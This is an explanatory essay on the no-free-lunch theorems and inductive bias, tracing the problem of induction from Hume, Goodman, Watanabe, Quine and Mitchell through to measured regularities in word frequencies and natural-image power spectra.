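# No-Free-Lunch Theorems and Whether the World's Structure Favours Some Inductive Biases

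## Learning from examples and why it needs assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorems are a family of mathematical results about learning from examples. The best known states that no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Wolpert (2020), their main author, describes them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* as a formal version of doubts about induction that go back at least to David Hume, who argued that past observations never logically guarantee the next one. The usual reply is that possible problems do not all occur equally often in the world. People, animals and machines do learn, and many of them seem to start from similar expectations, for instance that similar things behave alike. Researchers still disagree about how far the structure of the world favours such expectations,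 and about whether it would lead very different learners to the same concepts. A small puzzle about whole numbers can introduce most of these disagreements.

### Three known values out of nineteen

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) poses this puzzle. An unknown function f maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. We know only that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. What is f(0)?

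The function f, which assigns the true output to each input, is called the target function, and the three known pairs are called the training set. A learner is any rule that takes a training set and returns predictions for inputs outside it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that this definition covers methods that continue a pattern, methods that predict that every pattern will break, and methods that give one fixed answer, such as 7, whatever the data.

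Comparing learners requires a score. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, with no credit for near misses. If f(0) is 9, the guess 8 gets the same score as the guess 0. The off-training-set error is the error rate on inputs absent from the training set, which in the puzzle are the other sixteen. Most of learning theory instead uses the error rate on all inputs, including those in the training set. A learner that memorises the three pairs and guesses at random elsewhere has an expected error of about 95% over the sixteen new inputs but about 80% over all nineteen, entirely because of the three it memorised. Wolpert holds that the off-training-set error is the more natural measure of generalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that it is clearly better when labels are noisy, because the learner then still has something to estimate even on inputs it has seen.

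### What the examples leave open

Sixteen values of f are unknown, and each could be any of nineteen numbers, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) agree with the training set. Exactly 19^15 of them have f(0) = 0, 19^15 have f(0) = 1, and so on up to 18. The three examples eliminate all but one in 6,859 of the original 19^19 functions, but they do not narrow down the value of f(0).

Most people still answer 0, because the rule f(x) = x fits so neatly. But the rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits in arithmetic modulo 19, where only the remainder after division by 19 counts. At 4 the formula gives −15, which is 4 modulo 19. At 8 it gives 217, or 11 × 19 + 8, and at 11 it gives 790, or 41 × 19 + 11. At 0, however, it gives 9 instead of 0.

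The cubic rule equals x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). The added product is zero at the three known inputs and, since 19 is prime, nowhere else. The two rules therefore agree on the whole training set and disagree on all sixteen remaining inputs. If the target is x, a learner that chooses the cubic rule fits the training set perfectly but has an off-training-set error of 100%. The same is true of a learner that chooses x when the target is the cubic rule.

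### Why a small class does not settle it

One reasonable argument for the answer 0 is that it comes from a rule in a smaller family. There are 361 lines of the form a₁x + a₀ modulo 19, and 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Some polynomial in the larger family fits any three values, so finding one that fits the examples tests nothing. In the puzzle, nineteen of them fit, and each gives a different value for f(0), so every value is possible. Only one line fits the three examples, and its fit is a real test because three values picked at random would fall on a line only one time in nineteen.

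Learning theory turns this intuition into a guarantee. Suppose that n examples arrive independently from a fixed source, and that the learner has committed itself beforehand to a class of N rules. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule in the class has a true error (over all inputs, old and new) that exceeds its training error by more than

√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This is a special case of a bound that Wilson (2025) uses in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* to explain why large models generalise. With three examples and 95% confidence, it is above 1 even for the lines, so it is uninformative. It tightens with more examples, and a small class needs fewer of them than a large one to reach the same bound.

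The formula depends on only one property of the class, its size N. There are also 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and exactly one of them fits the training set, the cubic rule that predicts 9. Three random values would fit some member of this family one time in nineteen, just as with lines. Judea Pearl saw in 1978 that any class with the same number of functions would have the same guarantee, whatever the functions were like, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023). Classes of simple functions do tend to be small, because there are fewer short descriptions than long ones, but a small class can also be made up of complicated functions.

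The x³ − 4x² family was built from the leading terms of a rule that was itself built from the examples. The guarantee requires a class fixed in advance, so the family is disqualified as a choice made after the fact. But this gives no reason for choosing lines. A learner could have committed to the x³ − 4x² family before seeing any examples, and the formula would have applied to it in the same way. If the target was the cubic rule, that learner would have done well and the line-fitter would have failed. Ebtekar and colleagues attribute the apparent difference to the reader's intuition, since without a prior preference for x and for lines the situation is formally symmetric.

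Saying that x is simpler is not enough either, because which rule is shorter depends on the notation. In ordinary notation x is shorter, but if a single symbol t(x) stands for the cubic rule, x becomes t(x) − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) and the cubic rule is shorter. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, makes "short" precise but still depends on the choice of programming language. Preferring polynomials of low degree does not always work either. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the function that maps the inputs 0 through 9 to 0 and 10 through 18 to 10, which is easy to describe in a sentence but which a preference for low degree fits very badly.

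### Overfitting and underfitting

The puzzle shows two ways a learner can go wrong. The first is overfitting, where the rule it returns does much better on the training set than on fresh cases. This happens if the learner can choose from all 130,321 polynomials, the target is x, and it returns the cubic rule, which is right on the three examples and wrong on all the other inputs. The class is large enough to include a rule that matches the target only on the inputs that happened to be in the training set.

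A learner underfits when its class contains nothing close to the target, so that even the training error is high. Underfitting doesn't show up on inputs 4, 8 and 11 because both families of 361 functions happen to fit them. If we add a fourth example, f(0) = 9, no line fits all four. A line can agree with the cubic rule on at most three of the nineteen inputs, since the difference between them is a cubic polynomial with at most three roots. The x³ − 4x² family has the same problem if the target is x. Of the 969 ways to pick three inputs, only 51 allow a line to match the cubic rule on all three, and the same 51 allow the x³ − 4x² family to match x. These are the triples whose sum leaves remainder 4 when divided by 19, as 4 + 8 + 11 = 23 does.

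So a small class protects against overfitting but risks underfitting, while the class of all functions does the opposite. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, stress that the mathematics treats these two risks unequally. Theorems bound the gap between training error and true error, but judging whether the class contains a good rule depends on what one knows about the domain and remains informal. They also caution against treating a perfect fit as a symptom of overfitting, because modern neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. The puzzle is consistent with this caution, since x also fits the data perfectly.

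Schaffer (1993), in *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, argued that protecting against overfitting relies on an assumption about the target, and is not a plain statistical improvement like collecting more data. He tested this on decision trees, which predict a label through a branching series of questions about an item's attributes. One strategy kept the full tree. The other could prune branches, and used held-back training data to decide how many. Items had five true-or-false attributes, each training set had 50 items, and noise flipped a tenth of the labels. When the true label copied the first attribute, the strategies differed in accuracy in 18 of 25 trials, and the pruning strategy was more accurate in all 18. Schaffer then made the label depend on parity, so that it was true when an odd number of the attributes were true. The strategies now differed in only five trials, and the full tree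 was more accurate in all five. Five trials are few, but when noise flipped a quarter of the labels, the full tree was more accurate in all 17 trials where the strategies differed.

Five attributes allow only 32 combinations, and 50 random items cover about four fifths of them, so the scores mostly reflect inputs already in the training data. The results are therefore better evidence about error over all inputs than about off-training-set error. This doesn't undermine Schaffer's main point that pruning improves accuracy when a small tree describes the target and reduces it when none does.

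### Inductive bias, hard and soft

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one prediction to another when the examples allow both. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their consistency with the examples, and Gordon and desJardins broadened the definition in 1995. The term is neutral. In the puzzle, a learner without a bias has no basis for predicting f(0).

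A restriction bias rules some functions out entirely. The line-fitter has one, since it returns a line whatever examples it is given. A soft bias allows every function but prefers some to others. The cleanest way to express a soft bias is as a prior, a weighting of the possible target functions fixed before any examples arrive. Each example then rules out the functions that contradict it, and the remaining functions keep their relative weights.

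Suppose first that the prior gives all 19^19 functions the same weight. After three examples, the 19^16 functions that fit them still have equal weights, so every value of f(0) has probability 1/19, as it did at the start. More examples would not help predict the output for any input not yet seen.

Suppose instead that half of the weight is split equally among the 361 lines and the other half is spread evenly over all 19^19 functions. The line x starts with a weight of 1/722. The data eliminate all but one part in 6,859 of the evenly spread half, leaving 1/13,718. That is one nineteenth of the line's weight, so the line ends up with 95% of the remaining weight, and the learner is about 95% confident that f(0) = 0 without having excluded any function in advance. If f(0) turns out to be 9, the lines lose all their weight and the learner goes back to a probability of 1/19 for each possible value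 at every unseen input, whereas the strict line-fitter has to keep a line that the data contradict. This makes soft biases attractive, but they still have to be chosen well. If the x³ − 4x² family took the place of the lines, the same arithmetic would give about 95% confidence that f(0) = 9.

Wilson uses curve-fitting to make the practical case for soft preferences. The learner may use polynomials up to degree 15, but the penalty on each coefficient grows with the power of x, so it uses high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Wilson compared this learner with a plain quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial on three target functions of varying complexity. At every training-set size, it matched the better of the two or beat both. Three hand-picked functions cannot establish that its preference for low powers is right in general, and Schaffer's parity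 problem shows that a badly matched preference can hurt performance. Still, the distinction between hard limits and soft preferences matters for large neural networks, which can represent an enormous range of functions. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to the debate over what language models mean for linguistics, argues that soft constraints shape the biases of such networks more than the hard limits on what they can represent.

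### Four questions

In the puzzle, all learners appear to be equal on average over all problems. Over the 19^16 functions that fit, the answer 0 is right exactly as often as 9, or as the 7 given by the learner that always answers 7. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this observation to learning in general, but what they imply depends heavily on the conditions they assume.

The world seems to be far from that average. Fewer than one in a billion billion of the 19^19 possible functions is a line, yet people meet straight-line relationships constantly. This suggests that real problems are distributed very unevenly across the possible functions, though how unevenly, and in what respects, has to be measured.

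Even if some problems are more common in the world than others, that alone would not show that one bias suits most of them. Wolpert insists that a learner's success depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it faces, and that a non-uniform distribution does not by itself favour any particular method. For example, a world full of rules beginning x³ − 4x² would be as far from uniform as a world full of lines, but a learner that fits lines would do badly in it.

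Learners that share an inductive bias may also share abstractions, which are summaries that leave out many details but keep what is needed to predict things elsewhere. Suppose the target function is f(x) = x, and one line-fitting learner sees its values at 4, 8 and 11 while another sees them at 2 and 5. Both learn a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, although they have no examples in common, and those two numbers summarise a table of nineteen values. Brains and artificial networks can compute the same predictions in far more ways, so it is much less obvious that they would summarise the world in the same way.

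## 1739 to 1980: the problem of induction and the first arguments for bias

In the number puzzle, three known values of a function did not determine any of its other values. David Hume made a similar point about experience in general in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Philosophers call this the problem of induction, where induction means any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

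### Hume's argument

In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, Hume argues that nothing in a flame, considered by itself, implies that heat will follow. People expect heat because they remember that flames and heat have always occurred together. If reason takes them from this memory to a prediction, Hume argues, it must rely on the principle that cases we have not experienced resemble those we have. He then looks for an argument to support this principle and finds only two possible kinds.

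Hume considered two kinds of argument for the principle that nature is uniform. The first is a demonstration, as in mathematics, where denying the conclusion leads to a contradiction. No such proof is possible here, because we can imagine nature changing its course without contradiction. The second is an argument from experience, that nature has been uniform so far and so will probably stay uniform. But this argument infers unobserved cases from observed ones, so it presupposes the principle it is meant to support. Hume wanted to know what such inferences are based on. The entry *The Problem of Induction* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that he did not dispute that people make them.

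Hume also considers a reply that appeals to hidden powers. Past flames produced heat, so they must have had a power to produce it, and whatever has that power will produce heat again. Hume grants the power for the sake of argument. But we observe only how things look and feel, and one flame's having the power does not show that the next thing that looks like a flame has it too. Someone might answer that similar-looking things have always had similar powers, but Hume would then ask why that should continue, and the exchange could repeat forever.

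Hume attributed inductive inference to habit. After people have often felt heat near a flame, the sight of a flame brings the idea of heat to mind without any reasoning. This explains why people make predictions but gives no reason to expect the predictions to come true. In the *Enquiry* of 1748, Hume anticipated the objection that his own behaviour refuted his doubts. He replied that he was quite satisfied as someone who had to act, but that as a philosopher he still wanted to learn the foundation of the inference. Gerhard Schurz has more recently proposed a non-circular answer, which compares methods of prediction with one another instead of arguing that nature is uniform.

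### Goodman's new riddle

Both the uniformity principle and Hume's account of habit depend on resemblance, and neither specifies which resemblances matter. Nelson Goodman (1955), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, considered this a worse problem than induction's lack of justification. He saw little point in asking for a guarantee that predictions will come true, since nobody has one. We justify a deduction by showing that it follows valid rules, and we accept the rules because they agree with the deductions we are willing to make. When a rule and a deduction conflict, we revise one or the other. Goodman thought that induction needed no more justification than this, but that nobody had managed to state its rules.

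It is plausible that a generalisation gains support from its instances, but a rule for when this happens has to depend on more than logical form. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. Finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons, even though the two claims have the same form.

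Goodman's main example supposes that every emerald examined before a certain time t was green. A thing is "grue" if it is either examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue. All the emeralds in the sample are then grue as well as green, so by the rule they support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two claims disagree about every emerald first examined after t, just as the two rules in the number puzzle agreed on the training set and disagreed everywhere else. The grue hypothesis implies that the remaining emeralds are blue, not that any emerald changes colour.

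Goodman argues that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since "green" needs the same kind of definition in a language that starts with different words. He defines "bleen" as applying to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who start with "green" and "blue" must mention t to define "grue" and "bleen", but people who start with "grue" and "bleen" must mention t to define "green", as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Banning generalisations that mention particular times or places would not solve the problem either, because "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

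Goodman writes, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." If the next emerald is green, it will resemble earlier emeralds in being green, and if it is blue, it will resemble them in being grue. The claim that the future resembles the past therefore rules out nothing until someone specifies in which respects.

In the lecture that followed, Goodman proposed favouring words that people have used in many past predictions, such as "green", over words with no such record, such as "grue". Like Hume's account, this describes our habits but does not explain why the words we happen to use should suit the world.

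### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s Satosi Watanabe proved that counting common properties cannot show green emeralds to be more alike than grue ones, so similarity measured this way does not settle the matter. He called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Andersen's story, because by such a count a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* gives a general proof in terms of predicates, but for a finite number of objects a short counting argument is enough.

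Given k objects that we can tell apart, we can treat every set of them as a property, which the members of the set have and the other objects lack. Each object is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2^k sets. If a set has to contain both A and B, only the other k − 2 objects remain to be decided, so 2^(k−2) sets contain both. Likewise, 2^(k−2) sets contain A without B, 2^(k−2) contain B without A, and 2^(k−2) contain neither. These numbers are the same whichever two objects we pick.

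With k = 4, let A, B and C be swans and D the duckling. There are 16 properties, and any two birds share 2² = 4 of them.

| Pair | Properties that both have |
|---|---|
| Swan A and swan B | {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, C, D} |
| Swan A and duckling D | {A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D}, {A, B, C, D} |

Each bird in a pair also has four properties that the other lacks. If similarity is the number of shared properties divided by the number that at least one bird has, every pair scores 4/12, or one third.

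The count also affects prediction. Suppose we learn only that swan A carries a parasite. Eight of the sixteen sets include swan A, so any of those eight could be the set of carriers. Four of them include swan B and four include duckling D, so if all sets count equally, we have no more reason to suspect swan B than the duckling.

To get the expected answer, we have to give some properties more weight. If {A, B, C}, the property of being a swan, counts five times as much as any other, swans A and B share 8 units of weight out of 16, while A and D share 4 out of 16. If we give the extra weight to {A, D} instead, the scores swap and swan A resembles the duckling twice as much as it resembles swan B, so which pair is more similar depends entirely on the weights.

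Many philosophers respond that most of these sets are not real properties. Blumson shows that shortening the list often doesn't help. If we keep only properties that something has, we lose the empty set, and every pair still scores one third. If we keep only the most specific properties, each true of a single object, every pair scores zero. Blumson argues that the philosopher David Armstrong's influential theory, which allows conjunctive properties but no negative or disjunctive ones, has the same result. Blumson concludes that similarity depends on shared properties, weighted by how natural or important they are.

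Counting only a few basic features, such as colour and size, gives every other feature a weight of zero, and the choice of features affects which objects count as similar. Suppose one bird is white and large, a second is white and small, and a third is grey and small. The third bird agrees with the second on size and with the first on nothing. Now replace size with "matched", which is true of birds that are either white and large or grey and small. Colour and matchedness together determine size, so the new description contains the same information. The third bird now agrees with the first, since both are matched, and with the second on nothing. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats grue emeralds and ugly ducklings as cases of a single theorem about this dependence on language.

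### Quine's innate sense of similarity

In the essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued that people and animals are born with a standard of similarity, which in effect supplies the missing weights. In his example, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that without such a standard no creature could acquire a habit, because all stimuli would seem equally alike. Hume's explanation of induction by habit therefore requires an innate bias.

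Quine called the built-in standard a quality space. We can picture it as a map on which things a creature treats as similar lie close together, and the creature extends what it learns about one point to nearby points. This also answers Goodman's riddle, at least as a description of what people do, because two green emeralds lie close together on the human map, while a green one and a blue one lie far apart even if both are grue.

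An innate sense of similarity could still be useless for prediction. Quine used natural selection to explain why ours is useful. He argued that creatures that are always wrong in their inductions tend to die before reproducing, while those whose spacing of qualities leads to better predictions tend to leave more offspring. If that spacing is hereditary, it will spread.

Quine described the innate standard as scientifically unjustified and offered natural selection as a partial explanation of its success, not as a justification of induction. He set aside the question of why nature has any regularities. In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), he separated the task of clarifying concepts from the task of establishing laws by proof, and he thought philosophy had got no further than Hume on the second.

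### How much evolution explains

The most direct objection is that the explanation uses induction. Biologists infer natural selection from fossils, breeding and the distribution of species, and we need a further induction to expect that what worked for our ancestors will work tomorrow. Quine accepted this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he held that even the claim that science is our best way to find out about the world must be based on science, and he accepted any circularity this involved. He saw no standpoint outside science from which to judge it.

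Quine also replied that sceptical doubts arise within science. To call a perception an illusion, for example, we must already take other perceptions to be accurate. His critics Barry Stroud and Michael Williams took him to be using science to defeat the sceptic's argument. The dissertation chapter *Escape from the Humean Predicament* instead reads him as arguing that the doubts do not matter in practice, because a working theory can have a pragmatic justification without a logical one.

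Circularity is less damaging to an explanation than to a justification. Biologists might have found that our sense of similarity came from a process unrelated to successful prediction, which would have been a serious problem for science by its own standards. So the evolutionary account is a test that science could have failed. But passing it is weak evidence, because bad methods can pass similar tests. For example, a learner that expects every pattern to break has nearly always predicted wrongly, but by its own rule, that long run of failures is a reason to expect success.

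Goodman's riddle applies to natural selection too. A creature that groups things by grue, with t set to a date next year, would so far have treated every leaf and fruit exactly as a creature that groups things by green would, and left just as many offspring. Selection therefore cannot have favoured one over the other. A biologist could object that the first creature would need an internal calendar, and that nothing known would make one evolve. This is a good scientific reason to think that we are not such creatures, but it assumes that current biology will still hold after t.

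Selection also favours survival and reproduction, which do not always require correct predictions. An animal that flees from every rustle in the grass may be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still outlive one that waits to check. *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism* (Hubálek, 2025) connects Quine with the Darwinian idea that organisms cope with their environments without necessarily copying the world's structure. If that connection is right, the objection does limited damage to Quine's position, since he claimed only that our innate standards give reasonable success in simple predictions. It does narrow what evolution can explain, because the standards would suit the environments our ancestors lived in. Quine's example was colour, which is prominent in human perception and helps us find food but is not a basic category in physics.

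The evolutionary argument offers even less for theoretical science, since our ancestors gained nothing from correct intuitions about particles or distant galaxies. Quine agreed that science moves away from "the immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" (quoted in Evolving Thoughts, *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo. In Quine's view, we make such changes by trial and error, keeping the new groupings that lead to better predictions. This explains how people can outgrow their innate standards of similarity, but deciding which groupings to trust takes another induction.

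An innate sense of which fruits are alike does not explain why simple theories of matter should succeed. Quine held that scientists do more than extend observed regularities to similar cases. They also invent hypotheses about things nobody can observe and test the consequences. When conflicting hypotheses have the same consequences, scientists choose partly by simplicity. Quine suggested that the simpler hypothesis may have a better chance of confirmation, but the dissertation chapter notes that it is controversial why a pragmatic virtue like simplicity should bear on truth.

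Later defenders of induction have tried to explain more of its success by the way the world is organised. *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) argues that we should treat many clusters of properties as natural kinds if they matter for explanation or induction. On Boyd's view, some mechanism keeps the properties of such a kind together, as interbreeding and common descent do for a species, so observing a few of them helps predict the rest. Hilary Kornblith argued in 1993 that human concepts suit such kinds, because people readily assume that members of a kind share a hidden nature. John Norton holds that each successful induction relies on facts about its particular subject, for instance that samples of the same material usually conduct electricity alike, so induction needs no principle about nature as a whole.

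These proposals are more informative than a general appeal to uniformity. They explain why a piece of copper is a better guide to other copper than one man in an audience is to the rest of the audience. But Goodman had already seen that the same riddle arises for the background generalisations they rely on. We take observations of iron and rubber to support "things of the same material conduct alike" but not "things of the same material, or on the same desk, conduct alike", and we need a reason for treating the two claims differently.

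### Mitchell's unbiased learner

In 1980 Tom Mitchell brought the same issue into computer science with *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He studied programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into positive and negative. Such a program keeps every hypothesis consistent with the examples, rather than picking one. Mitchell called this collection the version space. The program labels a new item with confidence only when all the remaining hypotheses agree.

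Mitchell showed that a program never learns to label anything new if it begins with every possible hypothesis about how to sort the items, though this might seem the most objective starting point. If a hypothesis fits the training examples, switching its label for one item outside the training set gives another hypothesis that fits them equally well. The remaining hypotheses therefore form pairs that disagree about that item, and exactly half of them label it positive.

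For example, suppose that items can be large or small, red or blue, and round or square. This gives eight kinds of item and 2^8 = 256 hypotheses about which kinds are positive and which are negative. The program learns that large red round items and small red round items are positive and that large blue round items are negative. This leaves 32 hypotheses, which split 16 to 16 on each of the five other kinds. Even after the program has seen seven of the eight kinds, two hypotheses remain, and they classify the eighth kind differently.

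Now suppose that the program considers only hypotheses that list required features, such as "red" or "red and round". After the same three examples, only these two remain. Both classify the three unseen kinds of blue item as negative, and they differ only on red squares. This restriction bias lets the program go beyond its examples. But if the true rule is "red, or both small and square", both hypotheses will wrongly classify small blue squares as negative.

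Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists Mitchell's argument as a step between Hume and the theorems of the 1990s, which extended the count from this one program to learners in general. Mitchell then asked which biases a designer could defend, including knowledge of the subject, the purpose of the learned rule, knowledge of where the examples came from, a preference for simplicity, and analogy with earlier learning. He wanted researchers to make these biases as explicit as the training examples so they could study how each affects what a program learns.

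## 1935 to 2009: regularities measured in natural data

Mitchell suggested that a designer could justify a bias by knowing where the examples came from. By 1980 linguists and television engineers had been gathering such knowledge for decades, and vision scientists soon joined them. They counted words and measured pixel brightness, and found the same few patterns in very different samples. It is less clear how far these patterns favour any particular learner.

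### Word frequencies

The linguist George Kingsley Zipf popularised the best-known of these patterns in a 1935 book, although the stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup may have noticed it first, according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*. If the words of a long text are ranked from most to least common, the word of rank r occurs about 1/r as often as the most common word, so the second occurs about half as often and the third about a third as often. This is a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, and here the exponent is −1. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

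*Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) plots the curve for the *Aeneid* in Latin, *Don Quijote* in Spanish and *David Copperfield* in English, and reports rather large variation in the exponent. In *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies*, Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015) found a power law that held over several orders of magnitude in long literary texts in four languages. Very rare words depart from the original law because their frequencies fall off with an exponent above 2.

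*Moby Dick* has about 210,000 words, 18,855 of them different. If their frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the most common word would make up 9.6% of the book and the hundred most common words half of it. The most common word actually occurs 14,086 times, or 6.7% of the total. Information theory measures such unevenness in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking out one word from 18,855 equally common ones takes 14.2 bits, but with exact Zipf frequencies it takes an average of only 10.1. A learner using only those frequencies therefore needs about four fewer bits per word.

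In 1957 the psychologist George Miller showed that random typing produces nearly the same curve, so the curve alone is not good evidence that texts are far from uniformly random. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) gives a general derivation. In a simple case, the typist is equally likely to press any of 26 letters or the space bar. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and divides the frequency of each by 27. Frequency therefore falls roughly as rank to the power −ln 27/ln 26, or −1.01.

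On this keyboard every string of a given length is equally likely, so no learner can predict the next key correctly more than one time in 27 on average. Short words are still more common than long ones, because a word ends as soon as the typist hits the space bar. Word frequencies can therefore follow a Zipf-like curve even when every key is equally likely.

Real texts differ from random typing. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, compared the two with three statistical tests and found that they differed even when the typist's parameters were set from the real text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a more direct argument in 1951. He showed English speakers a passage with the last character missing and counted how many guesses they needed. Given about 100 characters of context, the missing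 character carried between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information, compared with 4.75 bits for a key on the random keyboard. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, puts the redundancy of English at about 75% on this basis. This predictability rules out uniformity, which the slope of Zipf's curve does not.

### The power spectrum of images

A black-and-white photograph assigns a brightness to each position, so it is a function like those in the number puzzle. Guessing a hidden pixel from the visible ones is a learning problem. With 256 × 256 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are 256^65,536 possible images, and nearly all of them look like television static.

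Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six photographs of places in England and Greece with no buildings, roads or other artificial objects. Any image is a sum of striped patterns called gratings, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Spatial frequency is the number of stripes that fit into a given width, and the power spectrum gives the squared strength of the gratings at each frequency f. Static has a flat spectrum, but in all six photographs the strength fell roughly as 1/f, so the power fell roughly as 1/f². Engineers had seen this earlier, and Ruderman traces the first report of a power law to a 1957 study of television signals.

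Field explained why 1/f² is a natural value. On a plane where each grating's distance from the centre is its frequency, the ring between f and 2f has an area proportional to f². The power at each point in the ring is proportional to 1/f², so every such ring contains the same total power. A photographer who steps back makes every pattern finer and shifts its power into a higher ring, but the totals stay equal. A world in which objects appear at every distance, with no special size, should look like this on average. Field named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions. He also called six images an extremely small sample that could prove nothing.

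In a larger study in 1994, *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek photographed woods in New Jersey in spring, taking 45 images with a wide view and 25 with a narrow one. They measured the logarithm of brightness and found that its power fell as 1/f^(2−η), with η = 0.19 ± 0.01, over a roughly 300-fold range of frequencies.

They also tested for similarity across scales without using the spectrum. They replaced each block of N × N pixels with its average, for six values of N from 1 to 32, and plotted how often each level of contrast occurred. Once they adjusted for overall contrast, the six curves lay on top of one another. If the pixels had been independent, averaging blocks of 32 × 32 would have cut the contrast to about 3% of its original level and turned the curve into a bell curve. Ruderman's review reports that contrast fell only as about N^(−0.2), to half its original level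 at N = 32. The exponent of the spectrum is also robust to crude changes in the data. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, recount that turning every pixel pure black or pure white moved η only from 0.19 to 0.20.

Newer measurements on large photograph collections used to train neural networks give steeper slopes. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, found that power fell as about 1/f³ in the STL10 collection. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports an exponent of 2.46 for ImageNet.

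| Images | Power falls as | Drop in power when frequency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| English and Greek scenes (Field) | 1/f² | 4-fold |
| New Jersey woods (Ruderman and Bialek) | 1/f^1.81 | 3.5-fold |
| Beaches (Ruderman) | about 1/f^2.3 | 4.9-fold |
| STL10 (Randono) | about 1/f³ | 8-fold |
| ImageNet (*The Shape of Events*) | 1/f^2.46 | 5.5-fold |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Ruderman and Bialek used the logarithm of brightness, while Randono shrank the pictures to 96 × 96 pixels and left out the horizontal and vertical frequencies. People also chose and framed the pictures in the newer collections, which may make them more orderly than a random view of the world. Still, the exponent clearly depends on the images, and Field's value of 2 is best read as a rough average. The exponent also depends on the type of camera. *The Shape of Events* gives only 1.48 for a version of ImageNet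 made for event cameras, which register changes in brightness and so emphasise edges.

### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

A steep spectrum means that nearby pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a simple calculation shows what this is worth to a learner. Suppose that the brightness values of two neighbouring pixels are jointly Gaussian, so that each follows a bell curve and the best guess for one is a linear function of the other. Let their correlation be 0.95. Once we know the first pixel, the remaining spread of the second is √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, of what it was. In bits, the saving is

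½ · log₂(1/(1 − 0.95²)) ≈ 1.7.

In uniformly random images the correlation is zero, and so is the saving, however many pixels are known.

The woods are less predictable than this example. Ruderman found that guessing a pixel from the one directly above or below it left an error nearly 70% as large as guessing without any information, which by the same formula saves about half a bit. Using all eight surrounding pixels cut the error to about 50%, saving one bit, and adding the next ring of pixels cut it only to 45%. These guesses used only correlations between pairs of pixels. When Daniel Kersten asked people in 1987 to fill in a missing pixel in everyday pictures, their guesses implied that the rest of the picture supplied 65% of the pixel's information.

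Saving half a bit on every pixel that has another above it saves about 33,000 bits in a photograph of 256 × 256 pixels. A model that uses the pixel above therefore gives a typical photograph of the woods a probability about 2^33,000 times higher than a model with the same spread of brightness but independent pixels does. One photograph is therefore enough to reject the hypothesis that images are uniformly random.

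### The same spectrum without objects

A picture can keep all of this predictability and lose everything recognisable. Besides its strength, each grating has a phase, which fixes where its stripes lie. If we keep the strengths and choose the phases at random, the power spectrum stays exactly the same. The spectrum determines the average correlations between pairs of pixels, so those stay the same too, and knowing a neighbour helps predict a pixel as much as before. But an edge exists only where gratings of many frequencies line up. Random phases destroy that alignment, and the result looks like a bank of cloud. Randono calls noise of this kind "Cloud Noise" and proposes it as a better starting point than static for programs that generate images.

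*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) makes a related comparison between the 50,000 small photographs of the CIFAR10 collection and a set of computer-generated fractal noise images, which look nothing like them. The way power at different frequencies varies together is still very similar in the two sets, because it depends only on an image's statistics being the same on the left as on the right.

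A power law also reveals little about its cause. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) describes artificial images made by dropping opaque circles of random brightness on top of one another, which have nearly power-law spectra. But power-law spectra also occur in images where nothing fully hides anything else. Mammograms, made with X-rays that pass through tissue, have power-law spectra that are usually steeper.

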